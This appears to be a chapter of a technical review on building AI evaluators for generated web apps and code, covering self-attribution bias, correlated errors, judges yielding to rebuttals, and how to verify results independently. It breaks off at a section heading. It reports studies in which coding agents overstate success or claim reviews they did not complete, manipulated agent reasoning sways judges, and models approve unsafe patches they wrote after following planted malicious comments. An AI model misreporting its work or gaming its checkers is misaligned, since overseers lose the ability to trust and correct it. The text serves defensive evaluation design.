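*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can catch its own errors because checking one claim is a narrower aim than producing the work, and because it can look for evidence it had no particular reason to seek earlier. Both reasons apply to an evaluator that uses the same model and opens a page to try a double booking. But the paper adds that shared blind spots remain when nobody examines the requirement in question, and it reports that when ten attempts by one model agreed on an answer, that answer was often wrong.

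Adding more evaluators does not necessarily solve this. Suppose an evaluator has a 0.95 probability of catching each of four obvious defects and a 0.2 probability of catching each of the other two, which are subtle. It still catches 4.2 of the six defects on average. Three such evaluators deciding by majority vote would also catch about 4.2, because they would be nearly certain to catch the obvious defects but even more likely to miss the subtle ones. The vote does cut false alarms from 1.05 to 0.15 on average. If a single vote were enough to fail a criterion, the three would catch about 5.0 defects but raise 3.0 false alarms.

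*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the general condition under which voting among judges makes accepted work less reliable. With enough attempts to choose from, this happens when voting multiplies false passes by more than it multiplies correct acceptances, which can occur when most judges miss the same mistakes. A second judge with different weaknesses is more useful than several copies of the first.

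### When an evaluator is worth its cost

Trębacz and colleagues weigh each comment from their code reviewer by its expected benefit. They take the chance that the comment is right times the cost it saves, then subtract the cost of checking it and the expected cost of a false alarm. The same reasoning gives a simple test for an evaluator as a whole. It is worth using when

D × c × (L − R) > T + M × f × F

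Here D is the number of unmet criteria, c is the chance of catching each one, L is the loss if a defect reaches users, and R is the cost of repairing it. T is the cost of testing, M is the number of met criteria, f is the false fail rate, and F is the cost of a false alarm, including the risk that the generator breaks a working feature.

If testing the build with six independent defects costs $10, as does each repair and each false alarm, the evaluator saves money when a defect that reaches users would cost more than about $15. If the generator and evaluator both overlook four of the six defects, that threshold rises to about $25. With a better generator that leaves an average of 0.3 defects per build, the threshold is about $121. This is the arithmetic behind Rajasekaran's view that an evaluator becomes overhead on tasks the generator does reliably alone. The benefit shrinks with the number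 of defects, while the cost of testing stays about the same.

L is usually the hardest number to estimate. It may be a few minutes of annoyance for a meeting-room page, but it could be enormous for a payment page. The inequality also compares the evaluator only with doing nothing, and unit tests or a second attempt at the build might be a better use of the same money.

Testing less often can help too. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) had a coding agent repair software, with a check that compared several possible next actions before the agent took one. Checking every step cost 2.32 times as much as not checking, and the agent solved 76.0% of the tasks. Checking only when the agent was about to finish, which was 4% of steps, cost 1.29 times as much as not checking, and the agent solved 76.6%, a negligible difference. Checks at fixed intervals did not work as well, so the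 timing mattered.

### Repeated rounds against one evaluator

An evaluator that catches 70% of defects might seem certain to find nearly all of them if it gets enough rounds. That would be true if every defect were equally easy to catch. It is not true of the build with four obvious defects and two subtle ones, even if the generator repairs everything in each report and breaks nothing else:

| Round | Defects left if all are equally easy to catch | Defects left if two are subtle | Share of remaining defects caught that round, if two are subtle |
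|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 21% |

When the same evaluator checks successive revisions, each round removes the faults it is good at finding and leaves the ones it tends to miss. Its reports get shorter partly because the work has improved. But a clean report in round three is weaker evidence that no defects remain than the 70% catch rate from round one would suggest.

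Repairs can strengthen the selection for faults the evaluator misses. Suppose the evaluator reports that Room A, booked from 10:00 to 11:00, accepted a second booking at 10:30. The generator adds a rule that refuses any request *starting* during an existing booking. The page now passes that test, but it still accepts a booking from 9:30 to 10:30. If the evaluator repeats only its original test, it will no longer detect the fault. This can happen without the generator intending it, because the evaluator stops asking for changes once its test passes.

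Starting again from scratch until the evaluator accepts has a similar limit. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that repeated attempts cannot remove the false passes of an imperfect checker. Iyengar gives an exact formula for the ceiling. If each independent attempt is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts correct work with probability t and incorrect work with probability f, then the chance of ending with correct work can never exceed

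t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

If a generator gets 20% of builds right, and an evaluator accepts 90% of good builds and 20% of bad ones, the chance of ending with an accepted good build is 53% even with unlimited retries. Three attempts reach 38% and ten reach 52%, so attempts beyond ten add almost nothing. Reducing false passes from 20% to 5% would raise the limit to 82%.

When Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each false pass, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. For a weak model it could be zero, because the harm from wrong solutions that passed outweighed the benefit of correct ones. They tested older models on short programming exercises, so the exact numbers will not carry over to web applications, but the ceiling applies to any checker that sometimes accepts bad work.

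The Qwen Team concludes that a checker has to keep improving along with the generator. A developer can get some of that benefit within a single build by changing the tests between rounds or withholding a few criteria until the end. The generator has never revised its work to meet the withheld criteria, so its results on them are a fairer measure of what the evaluator has missed.

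## Experiments on authorship and shared errors

An evaluator can be separated from the generator by running it in a new session, using a different model, or both. Starting a new session takes almost no extra work. A different model may notice defects that the generator's model misses, but it may also be worse at evaluating. Researchers have mostly tested these two kinds of separation one at a time, on code, questions and written answers. The evaluators in these experiments generally read the work instead of using it.

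### The same work in a new session

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) held a piece of work fixed and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the model rated work that appeared in a user's message in a new session. In the previous-turn version, the work was in the model's own last message, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In the same-turn version, the model wrote the work and rated it in a single reply. The baseline resembles an evaluator that runs on the same model as the generator but starts with a fresh context. The other two versions resemble a coding agent that checks its work in the same session it produced it in.

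Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same work more favorably when it appears as the model's own earlier output. Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced all ten. Every model showed the bias in some settings but not in others.

The main coding test used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems that come with tests. The researchers chose problems that an older Llama model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common and plausible. Each model wrote one patch per problem and rated its correctness out of 10, and the official tests determined whether the patch worked.

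The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Where the model's own patch appeared | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 100 |
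|---|---|---|
| A user's message in a new session | 0.99 | 1 |
| The model's previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| The same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 11 |

AUROC fell because the bias raised the ratings of wrong patches, the ones it is most important to catch, more than those of correct patches. If every rating had risen by one point, AUROC would not have changed.

These three figures seem to come from one pair of models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the paper is inconsistent about which one did the judging. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

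The bias also affected judgments of safety. In another test, the researchers planted code comments that appeared to come from the maintainers and asked for something dangerous, such as an insecure database query. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new session, but 0 after it had apparently sent the document itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

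Telling a model who had written the work made little difference to its ratings. When a patch appeared in a new session, the average rating usually changed by less than half a point out of 10 depending on whether the prompt named the judge as the author, named another model or gave no author. Hiding the author's name from an evaluator therefore helps little, and keeping the generator's conversation out of the evaluator's context matters much more.

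More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either. The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code. The bias weakened in some cases with longer reasoning, perhaps because the text between the work and the rating made the work seem less like the model's own.

These results are good evidence for judging work in a new session, even when the same model does the judging. But the experiments were short, and Khullar and colleagues did not test long conversations with many rounds or the automatic summaries that some harnesses rely on. It is unclear whether the bias would persist if a summary only mentioned the model's earlier work.

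### Why fixed examples overstate self-checking

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a coding agent can check its own patches when a user asks a follow-up question. The easy test is to collect patches from people or other models, run their tests, and insert each patch into the conversation as if the agent had just written it. The developer can then reuse the examples on every new model.

Khullar and colleagues also ran this kind of test. With patches from another model, AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn versions, as good as in a new session. It fell to 0.92 and 0.89 only when the model judged patches it had written itself. Across all pairings of judge and author, the inflated ratings were concentrated where both were the same model. The judges seem to have recognized their own work in some way, so placing another model's patch in the conversation did not reproduce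 the problem.

A developer who relied on fixed examples could also set the wrong threshold. If the failing patches in the collection all score below 6, the developer might decide to accept anything that scores at least 7. In real use, some of the agent's own failing patches might score 7 instead of 5 and be accepted. The developer can find this out only by testing the agent on work it has just produced.

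Fixed examples sometimes reveal the bias. In 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails, ratings shifted noticeably even though the judges had not chosen the actions. Presenting other authors' essays as the judge's own made seven of the ten models harsher on average about the essays' harmfulness. A fixed test can therefore miss, reveal or reverse the bias, so a developer cannot apply a standard correction.

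### Preference for a model's own style

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favor its own output when it compares several pieces of work. The pieces differ in content, unlike in the self-attribution tests, so a strong model may favor its own answer because it is the best one.

Khullar and colleagues recount that in 2024 Panickssery and colleagues linked GPT-4's preference for its own text to its ability to recognize that text. The same year, Wataoka and colleagues attributed the preference to familiarity, because a judge gives higher scores to text that is predictable to it, and its own text is. If familiarity is the cause, a new session will not remove the preference, because the familiar style is in the work itself.

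Recent measurements differ on how common self-preference is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked their own and each other's answers to medical questions, and each favored its own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Neither the quality of the answers, their order, nor explicit knowledge of who had written them explained the bias.

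*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that, of 20 models, eight favored their own work, nine marked it down, and three showed almost no bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the most self-favoring, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself. Developers therefore can't assume that every model favors its own work, or that a correction for one model will suit another.

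Some of a judge's apparent preference for its own answers is ordinary incompetence. A judge that cannot solve a hard problem may accept its own wrong answer, but it may accept a similar model's wrong answer just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by comparing how judges treated their own answers with how they treated answers from similarly capable models. On a set of mathematics problems, the measured bias fell by almost 99% on average. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, seven of eleven models still showed a significant preference for their own answers. Where the cause is incompetence, replacing the judge with an equally incompetent one from another company would achieve little.

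The type of judgment may also matter. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to risks to children, found no strong sign that its frontier judges favored their own model families. Those judges decided whether each response was acceptable, which may depend less on taste than ranking eight answers does.

For an evaluator of web applications, the risk depends on the criterion. It is lower when checking whether a page refuses an overlapping booking, where style hardly matters, than when judging originality. When Claude graded Claude's designs in Rajasekaran's loop, it could have rewarded a look simply because it was familiar. Using a different model is a more promising remedy here than starting a new session, but that model should probably come from another family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied judges that accept images as well as text. The models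 it tested tended to favor their own output, and in nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge also favored the other model's output.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. One dataset, from the Helm leaderboard, had 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two wrong models choosing at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed 60% of the time. In a larger dataset from Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

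Models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm a shared company mattered less than accuracy did. Kim and colleagues separated the two effects with a regression. Its coefficients imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, while a shared company adds only about 2 points. In the Hugging Face data, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8.

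*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure of similarity and, according to Kim and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Buying the best model from each of two companies may therefore not provide an independent evaluator.

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how often models share errors. Two models may pick the same wrong option because it is tempting. The answer key may also contain errors, in which case two accurate models can both be marked wrong for choosing the right answer. A web application can go wrong in many more ways, so two models are less likely to produce exactly the same bug, though they could still overlook the same requirement.

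Kim and colleagues also showed how shared errors affect judging by marking other models' answers against one model's answers. This judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. An evaluator that operates a page is partly protected from this. If it wrongly expects the page to refuse a double booking, it can still see the booking appear on the calendar.

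### Checking across model families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested directly whether a verifier from another model family catches more errors. They used 37 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek lines, with up to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. The main comparisons used the 21 models that had been further trained to act as assistants, and the rest were base versions without that training. A verifier received a problem and a proposed solution, reasoned about them and labeled the solution correct or incorrect.

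Lu and colleagues' main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. It is the improvement a developer would get from unlimited retries. In the earlier example, an imperfect evaluator could raise the generator's share of correct builds from 20% to at most 53%, a verifier gain of 33 points. Lu and colleagues checked the measure on 144 pairs of models by letting one model try up to ten times until the other accepted, and the real improvements followed the predicted ones closely.

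Models gained least from verifying their own solutions, slightly more from verifying those of other models in the same family, and most from verifying those of models from other families. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from models in their family. The more similar two models' solutions were in meaning, the more often the verifier accepted wrong ones, even when the models came from different families.

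One likely reason is that newer models already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. Qwen3 has probably already missed any mistake left in its solution once, so a second check by the same model adds little. Today's coding models also reason at length and test their own code, so a second check may well add little for them too.

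Verification also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

Part of the advantage of other families comes from how Lu and colleagues averaged their results. A strong model that checks itself has few mistakes to find. If it is right 90% of the time, the gain can't exceed 10 points. The average for other families includes weaker solvers, which leave more room for improvement. The finding about similar solutions makes it unlikely that averaging explains the whole advantage, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The study also defines "family" more narrowly than "company", counting Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families although both come from Alibaba.

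These results favor using a different model as the evaluator, and they suggest that giving the same model a new session is not enough. Each model that verified its own solutions gained little, even though it worked from a new prompt without the conversation that had produced them.

### Code review by a second model

Experiments with recent coding models give less support to the simple rule that a different model is better. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 4.7 write solutions to programming problems and then review either their own drafts or each other's. The reviewer could change the draft, so it could repair a failing program or break a working one:

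| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

Review by a different model did not always improve the drafts. GPT-5.5 made Claude's drafts worse. GPT-5.5's drafts gained 18.1 percentage points from Claude's review and 12.9 from GPT-5.5's own, a difference of only six problems. The reviewer's ability and how much the writer had left to fix seem to have mattered more than whether the two models differed. An evaluator that only reports faults would do less direct damage than these reviewers.

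*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that same-model review was slightly better than review by a different model on code, with an F1 of 40.7% against 37.2%, but much worse on documents, at 24.5% against 42.1%. The paper suggests that a model's knowledge of programming may help it review its own code, while documents benefit more from a new perspective. It also advises against using lightweight models as cross-model reviewers, because they scored only 24–27%.

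The case for using a second model was stronger when the budget allowed two reviews. One review by the same model and one by a different model caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two same-model reviews. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by strong models that both differed from the writer. The reviewers' misses were also not independent, since together they caught fewer errors than they would have if their misses had been independent.

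*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports the least encouraging result. Ten recent models reviewed code written by all ten. Each model judged 2,180 implementations, arranged in pairs of one correct and one wrong implementation of the same request by the same model. Four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 were stricter, but they also rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Depending on the reviewer, both verdicts were right for only 4–19% of the pairs.

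The paper summarizes each reviewer with Youden's J, the share of correct work it accepts minus the share of wrong work it accepts. A reviewer that accepts everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The invented evaluator in the first section, which accepted 95% of met criteria and 40% of unmet ones, would score 0.55. None of the ten models scored above 0.15.

Khullar and colleagues reported near-perfect separation of passing and failing patches in a new session, but those patches were for different problems, so a judge could do well partly by recognizing which problems were hard. BOBA's matched pairs remove that advantage. Its wrong implementations also rested on mistaken assumptions, which can look reasonable to any reviewer with no way to check them. The paper limits its conclusion to reviewers with the information provided in its experiments.

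A developer should therefore start the evaluator in a new session, whichever model it uses, since this removes a known bias and takes little effort. The coding results favor using the most capable tester available, even if it is the same model as the generator. A different model of similar ability is most worth paying for as a second evaluator, or when the criteria involve taste.

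## Experiments on persuasion by the generator's account

An evaluator that starts in a new session does not see the generator's conversation. But the harness still passes files between the two models, and many of those files contain the generator's description of its own work. If that description is wrong and the evaluator believes it, the new session has done little to make the evaluation independent.

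### How the generator's words reach the evaluator

In a typical build, the generator leaves a handoff note on what it built and how to start the application. On a long job it also keeps a progress summary. An evaluator that reads the summary to learn which features are ready will also read that the booking rules are "done and verified". Rajasekaran's evaluator at Anthropic read the source code, where a comment such as "prevents double bookings" could have influenced its verdict on double bookings. The generator may also answer a fault report by arguing that the behavior is intended, or press for a weaker criterion while the two agents negotiate a sprint contract. The finished page also contains messages the generator wrote, such as "Booking saved", which can appear even when the database holds no booking.

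A generator can mislead an evaluator without intending to. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose application could not find its database tables. A coding agent added code to create them and mistakenly reported that the tables would now exist. The same errors came back because the new code discarded every command it was supposed to run.

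Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and compared them with the agents' records. The records contradicted or did not support at least one claim in 37% of the reports. The researchers also classified 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had admitted after a user objected, and 69% of these overstated success. These claims probably overrepresent mistakes that users can easily notice.

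In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, without pressuring them to mislead anyone. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent read nothing from at least one file. Of these incomplete reviews, 53% claimed to be complete and another 28% did not mention the omission. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that looked at every file.

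An accurate summary also leaves out most of what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven across 5,851 coding sessions. When agents departed further from their plans, their reports tended to resemble those plans more closely. A handoff note may therefore be least reliable when the generator has departed from its plan.

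Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a harness can act on an admission of failure and should test a claim of success.

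Judge models are not good at spotting false claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models with five prompts on simulated customer-service tasks. No combination reached an AUROC above 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5), and the judges seemed to rely on confident closing language. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that manipulated reasoning from an agent can lead judges to accept more failed runs, and that changing the judge's instructions reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

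### Judges that give way when challenged

A generator that can reply to a fault report has a second chance to persuade the evaluator. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) studied how models respond to disagreement. Eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept those on which another model had given a different answer. About half of the original answers to these questions were correct. Each model then received the other answer in one of several ways. In the main comparison, the other answer came with full reasoning, either as a user's objection in the same conversation or next to the model's own answer in a new prompt, where the model was asked which was more accurate.

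On average, the models adopted the other answer 56.1% of the time when it came as an objection and 43.6% when they saw the two answers side by side. Of the eight models, only GPT-4o mini adopted it more often in the side-by-side version. A short assertion of the other answer, without reasoning, succeeded 84.5% of the time.

| How the other answer arrived | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
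|---|---|---|
| Side by side in a new prompt | 31% | 56% |
| Objection with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Short assertion without reasoning | 76% | 93% |

Accuracy rose in all three versions because half of the original answers were wrong. An evaluator that is usually right is more likely to lose accuracy by yielding. Suppose it reports 100 faults, of which 80 are real, and the generator disputes every one. If the evaluator yielded at the rates in the table, 66 of its verdicts would be right after side-by-side comparisons, 57 after objections with full reasoning and 38 after short assertions. If it ignored the objections, 80 would be right. However, these rates come from older models answering exam questions, and an evaluator that can reopen the page can better settle a dispute by checking it again.

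*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, found similar behavior in newer models. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, made judgments such as whether a response was unsafe or a text was written by AI. Repeating the question or making a trivial change to the prompt altered 2–9% of verdicts. Scripted challenges altered 25–71%, and challenges that another model adapted to the conversation altered 62–91%.

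Where the right answer was known, 56–63% of the changes under scripted challenges were for the worse, as were 70% under adaptive ones. This is partly because a judge that is usually right has more correct verdicts to lose. A single mild expression of doubt reversed 14% of two-way verdicts, such as safe or unsafe, but substantially moved only 0.5% of ratings on a five-point scale. This difference shrank over ten turns.

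The researchers chose borderline cases, which raised the rates for scripted challenges, and they did not test code review. Their judges were most easily persuaded when deciding from style alone whether a person or a machine had written a text. When an evaluator tests an application, its judgment of originality is probably just as easy to sway, but a finding such as a double booking that appears on the calendar should be easier to defend.

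AI models show the same weakness when they referee scientific papers. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), an AI referee raised its score for 81% of papers after a confident rebuttal that offered no new evidence, and lowered it for none. *ReviewerToo* (2025) also found that AI reviewers performed worse after rounds of author rebuttal.

### Withholding the account and hiding the author

The easiest defense is to keep the generator's notes, summaries and replies away from the evaluator. The evaluator still needs to know how to start the application and which test accounts to use, but the harness can collect those facts in a fixed form that leaves no room for comments on quality. The experiments on claims of success and on rebuttals support this defense only indirectly, because the judge did not operate an application in any of them. They do not show how much the defense would reduce false passes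 when the evaluator does operate one.

Hiding which model made the work takes almost no effort but probably helps little, since naming the model barely changed the ratings in Khullar and colleagues' experiments.

### Fixing the criteria before the work exists

If the evaluator sets its criteria before it sees the work, it cannot adjust them to match what the generator built. Sun and colleagues' system, described earlier, works this way. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checking programs for agents' tasks, likewise instructs its model to work out the expected result from the task, never from a solution.

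However, criteria written this way can reject good work. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 36 combinations of models and settings on writing such checks, and all 36 produced checks that were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. In the records the researchers analyzed, most false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to their task. Some of these checks required something that the task did not. For the booking page, a check might require the words "Room unavailable" when the user asked only for a refusal. Running the check on a known good solution would reveal this error, but a newly requested application has no such solution, so the developer has to compare each condition with the user's request.

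### Gathering evidence separately

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that a judge has to reread the files or repeat the critical steps itself, because an agent's record may not match the real outcome. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of grading 120 computer tasks. A program that inspected the final state agreed with people on 113 of them. A model that used the agent's reasoning and actions to choose which screenshots to examine agreed with people on 95. The comparison changes both the judge and the evidence, so it does not isolate the effect of relying on the agent's record.

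*RefCraft* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these defenses in one evaluator for web pages. In each of the benchmark's 300 tasks, a coding agent sees screenshots of one to five existing pages and builds a new page that borrows particular features from them, such as the colors of one and the layout of another.

For each task, models write and check a list of requirements, which ten web-development experts then revise. The coding agent never sees the list. It can use screenshots to improve its drafts, but the evaluator ignores those images and opens the finished page in its own browser. The evaluator captures five to ten main views, then clicks and types to reach the states that the requirements mention, trying up to four controls for each. It also tests narrower screens and awkward content, such as an empty list or one with 300 entries. If a measurement fails to run, the evaluator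 records it as missing, not as a pass.

A program checks the requirements that can be measured, such as whether a button changes the page. Gemini 3.1 Pro rates the others from 0 to 3. It receives the request, the reference images and the evaluator's screenshots and measurements, but not the page's source code or the name of the model that built the page. According to the instructions for writing the requirements, the code is withheld because it could contain a claim to have followed the reference colors. Before giving a rating, Gemini must write down what the request required, what it observed and how the two differ.

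Ten experts rated a sample of 100 pages. Wang and colleagues compared the evaluator's ratings with the experts' median rating using weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Weighted kappa was 0.64 overall, with 0.72 for visual attributes, 0.55 for interaction and 0.47 for visual style. This is good agreement for the evaluator as a whole, but the researchers did not test it with the source code or the maker's name visible, so how much blinding contributed is unknown.

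The evaluator's own measurements did make a clear difference. When the researchers left it only the screenshots, the evaluator could not settle 437 of 918 essential functions, up from 26, and 1,987 of 7,608 individual requirements, up from 15. Replacing the separate requirements with one overall rating raised scores by 42.3 points. This suggests that the overall rating is lenient, but the full method also combines results differently, capping a page's score at that of its weakest component.

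This design has two drawbacks for a developer who copies it. An evaluator that cannot see the code cannot identify the faulty line, which Rajasekaran's evaluator could do, though a second agent could look for the cause after the verdict is final. In a harness with several rounds, each fault report also reveals a hidden requirement. RefCraft avoids this second problem by grading each page only once.

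### Requiring an observed result

An evaluator that has to support each verdict with something it observed should be harder to persuade to drop a correct one. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tested a similar rule for code review, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. A reviewer examined a code change, and a critic challenged the review until the two agreed. Neither could edit the code during the discussion. On 100 real changes, the agreed reviews had an F1 of 0.457 when scored against human reviewers' comments, below the 0.495 of a single Claude reviewer alone. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, then dropped it after a confident reply that cited no code.

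Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions. The critic had to either cite code that contradicted the review or state a concern, and the reviewer could answer a concern only by citing code that confirmed or refuted it. F1 rose to 0.533 without additional agents. But they wrote the new instructions after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller on new code.

The equivalent rule for an application is that only a new observation can change a verdict. If the generator insists that the page rejects overlapping bookings, the evaluator tries to make one again and reloads the calendar. Sun and colleagues save the failed check in a form others can rerun, and Rosset and colleagues' verifier gives screenshots more weight than an agent's claims. Repeating tests takes time, and the rule does little to protect the evaluator from persuasion on criteria such as originality, which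 no single observation can settle.

### Starting each round in a fresh context

Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting a disputed answer in a new session, as an evaluation task. A harness can follow this advice by starting a new evaluator for every round, so that its context contains no earlier arguments. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a company's code-review tool that starts each reviewer without the conversation history of the agent that called it. Starting a new session also avoids self-attribution bias.

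The new evaluator has to learn the application from scratch. It may also judge an unchanged feature differently, as *Jagged Judges* suggests, where 2–9% of verdicts changed without any challenge. The harness can reduce both problems by passing on the steps and observed results of earlier tests without the arguments about them.

### Critique within a team

Another possible defense is to have several agents criticize each other's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of one manager and eight programmers. The agents in each team all ran on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.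 The study compared the teams with a single agent, usually over about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. With three of the five models, the share of cases caught was 35 to 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With the other two, the difference was 5 points or less.

Mutual critique did not reliably help, whether the team had dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other or a manager who reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file, worked for three models but unevenly for the other two. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It also worked best on a second task, a news recommender, though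 it closed only part of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6.

The main problem on the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams ran the complete program less often, so they discovered fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Statistically controlling for testing, discovery and attempted repair reduced the single agent's average advantage from 24 points to 4. The link was weaker on the recommender task.

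The same thing could happen with a booking page if each reviewer checked one part and nobody tried to reserve a room. A developer can guard against this by making one evaluator responsible for the whole application. In the study, however, the safety lead was also a builder who could edit the code, and the study measured a choice between safety and cost, not the number of bugs found. It therefore supports giving one agent clear responsibility more than it supports separating the evaluator from the generator.

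### When the generator had a good reason

The main objection to withholding the generator's account is that some of its explanations are correct. Suppose the booking page should send a confirmation email, but the test environment has no mail service. The generator has checked that the message is waiting to be sent, and its account explains why. An evaluator without that account will find no email and reject a working feature.

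*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of reviews from CodeRabbit, a commercial code-review agent, and accepted 36.4%. The main reasons for rejection were invalid suggestions and conflicts with the project's usual practices. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) also documents false alarms from agents that misunderstood the code. Missing knowledge of a project is a plausible cause of many false fails, but developers can be wrong to reject a comment, and neither study compared reviewers with and without the builder's explanation.

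An evaluator can be given more context without being given the generator's arguments. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that giving a model judge the source material behind a piece of work raised its recall of errors by 32 percentage points. The paper concludes that a judge needs only a narrow part of the context it could be given. For an evaluator testing an application, that part would include the user's full request, the project's rules and the known limits of the test environment.

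How much false fails matter also depends on which error is more common. In *TeamBench* (2026), which gives agents in a team strictly separate roles, verifiers accepted 49.4% of failed work and rejected only 6.6% of good work. With an evaluator like that, a few more false fails would be acceptable in exchange for a large reduction in false passes. The checking programs in *VerifierBench* had the opposite problem, so withholding useful context from the programs' writers could make it worse.

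A compromise is to let the generator answer a fault report with a fact that the evaluator can test, such as "unsent messages are stored in the outbox table". *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) warns that an earlier answer can focus a checker but also anchor it to that answer, even when the answer is presented as an untrusted claim. The evaluator should therefore test the page first and see the generator's statement only if a criterion fails. A new session can then check the outbox table and change the verdict only if the message is there. This adds one short session for each disputed fault.

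## Comparisons of reading code, viewing screenshots and using the program

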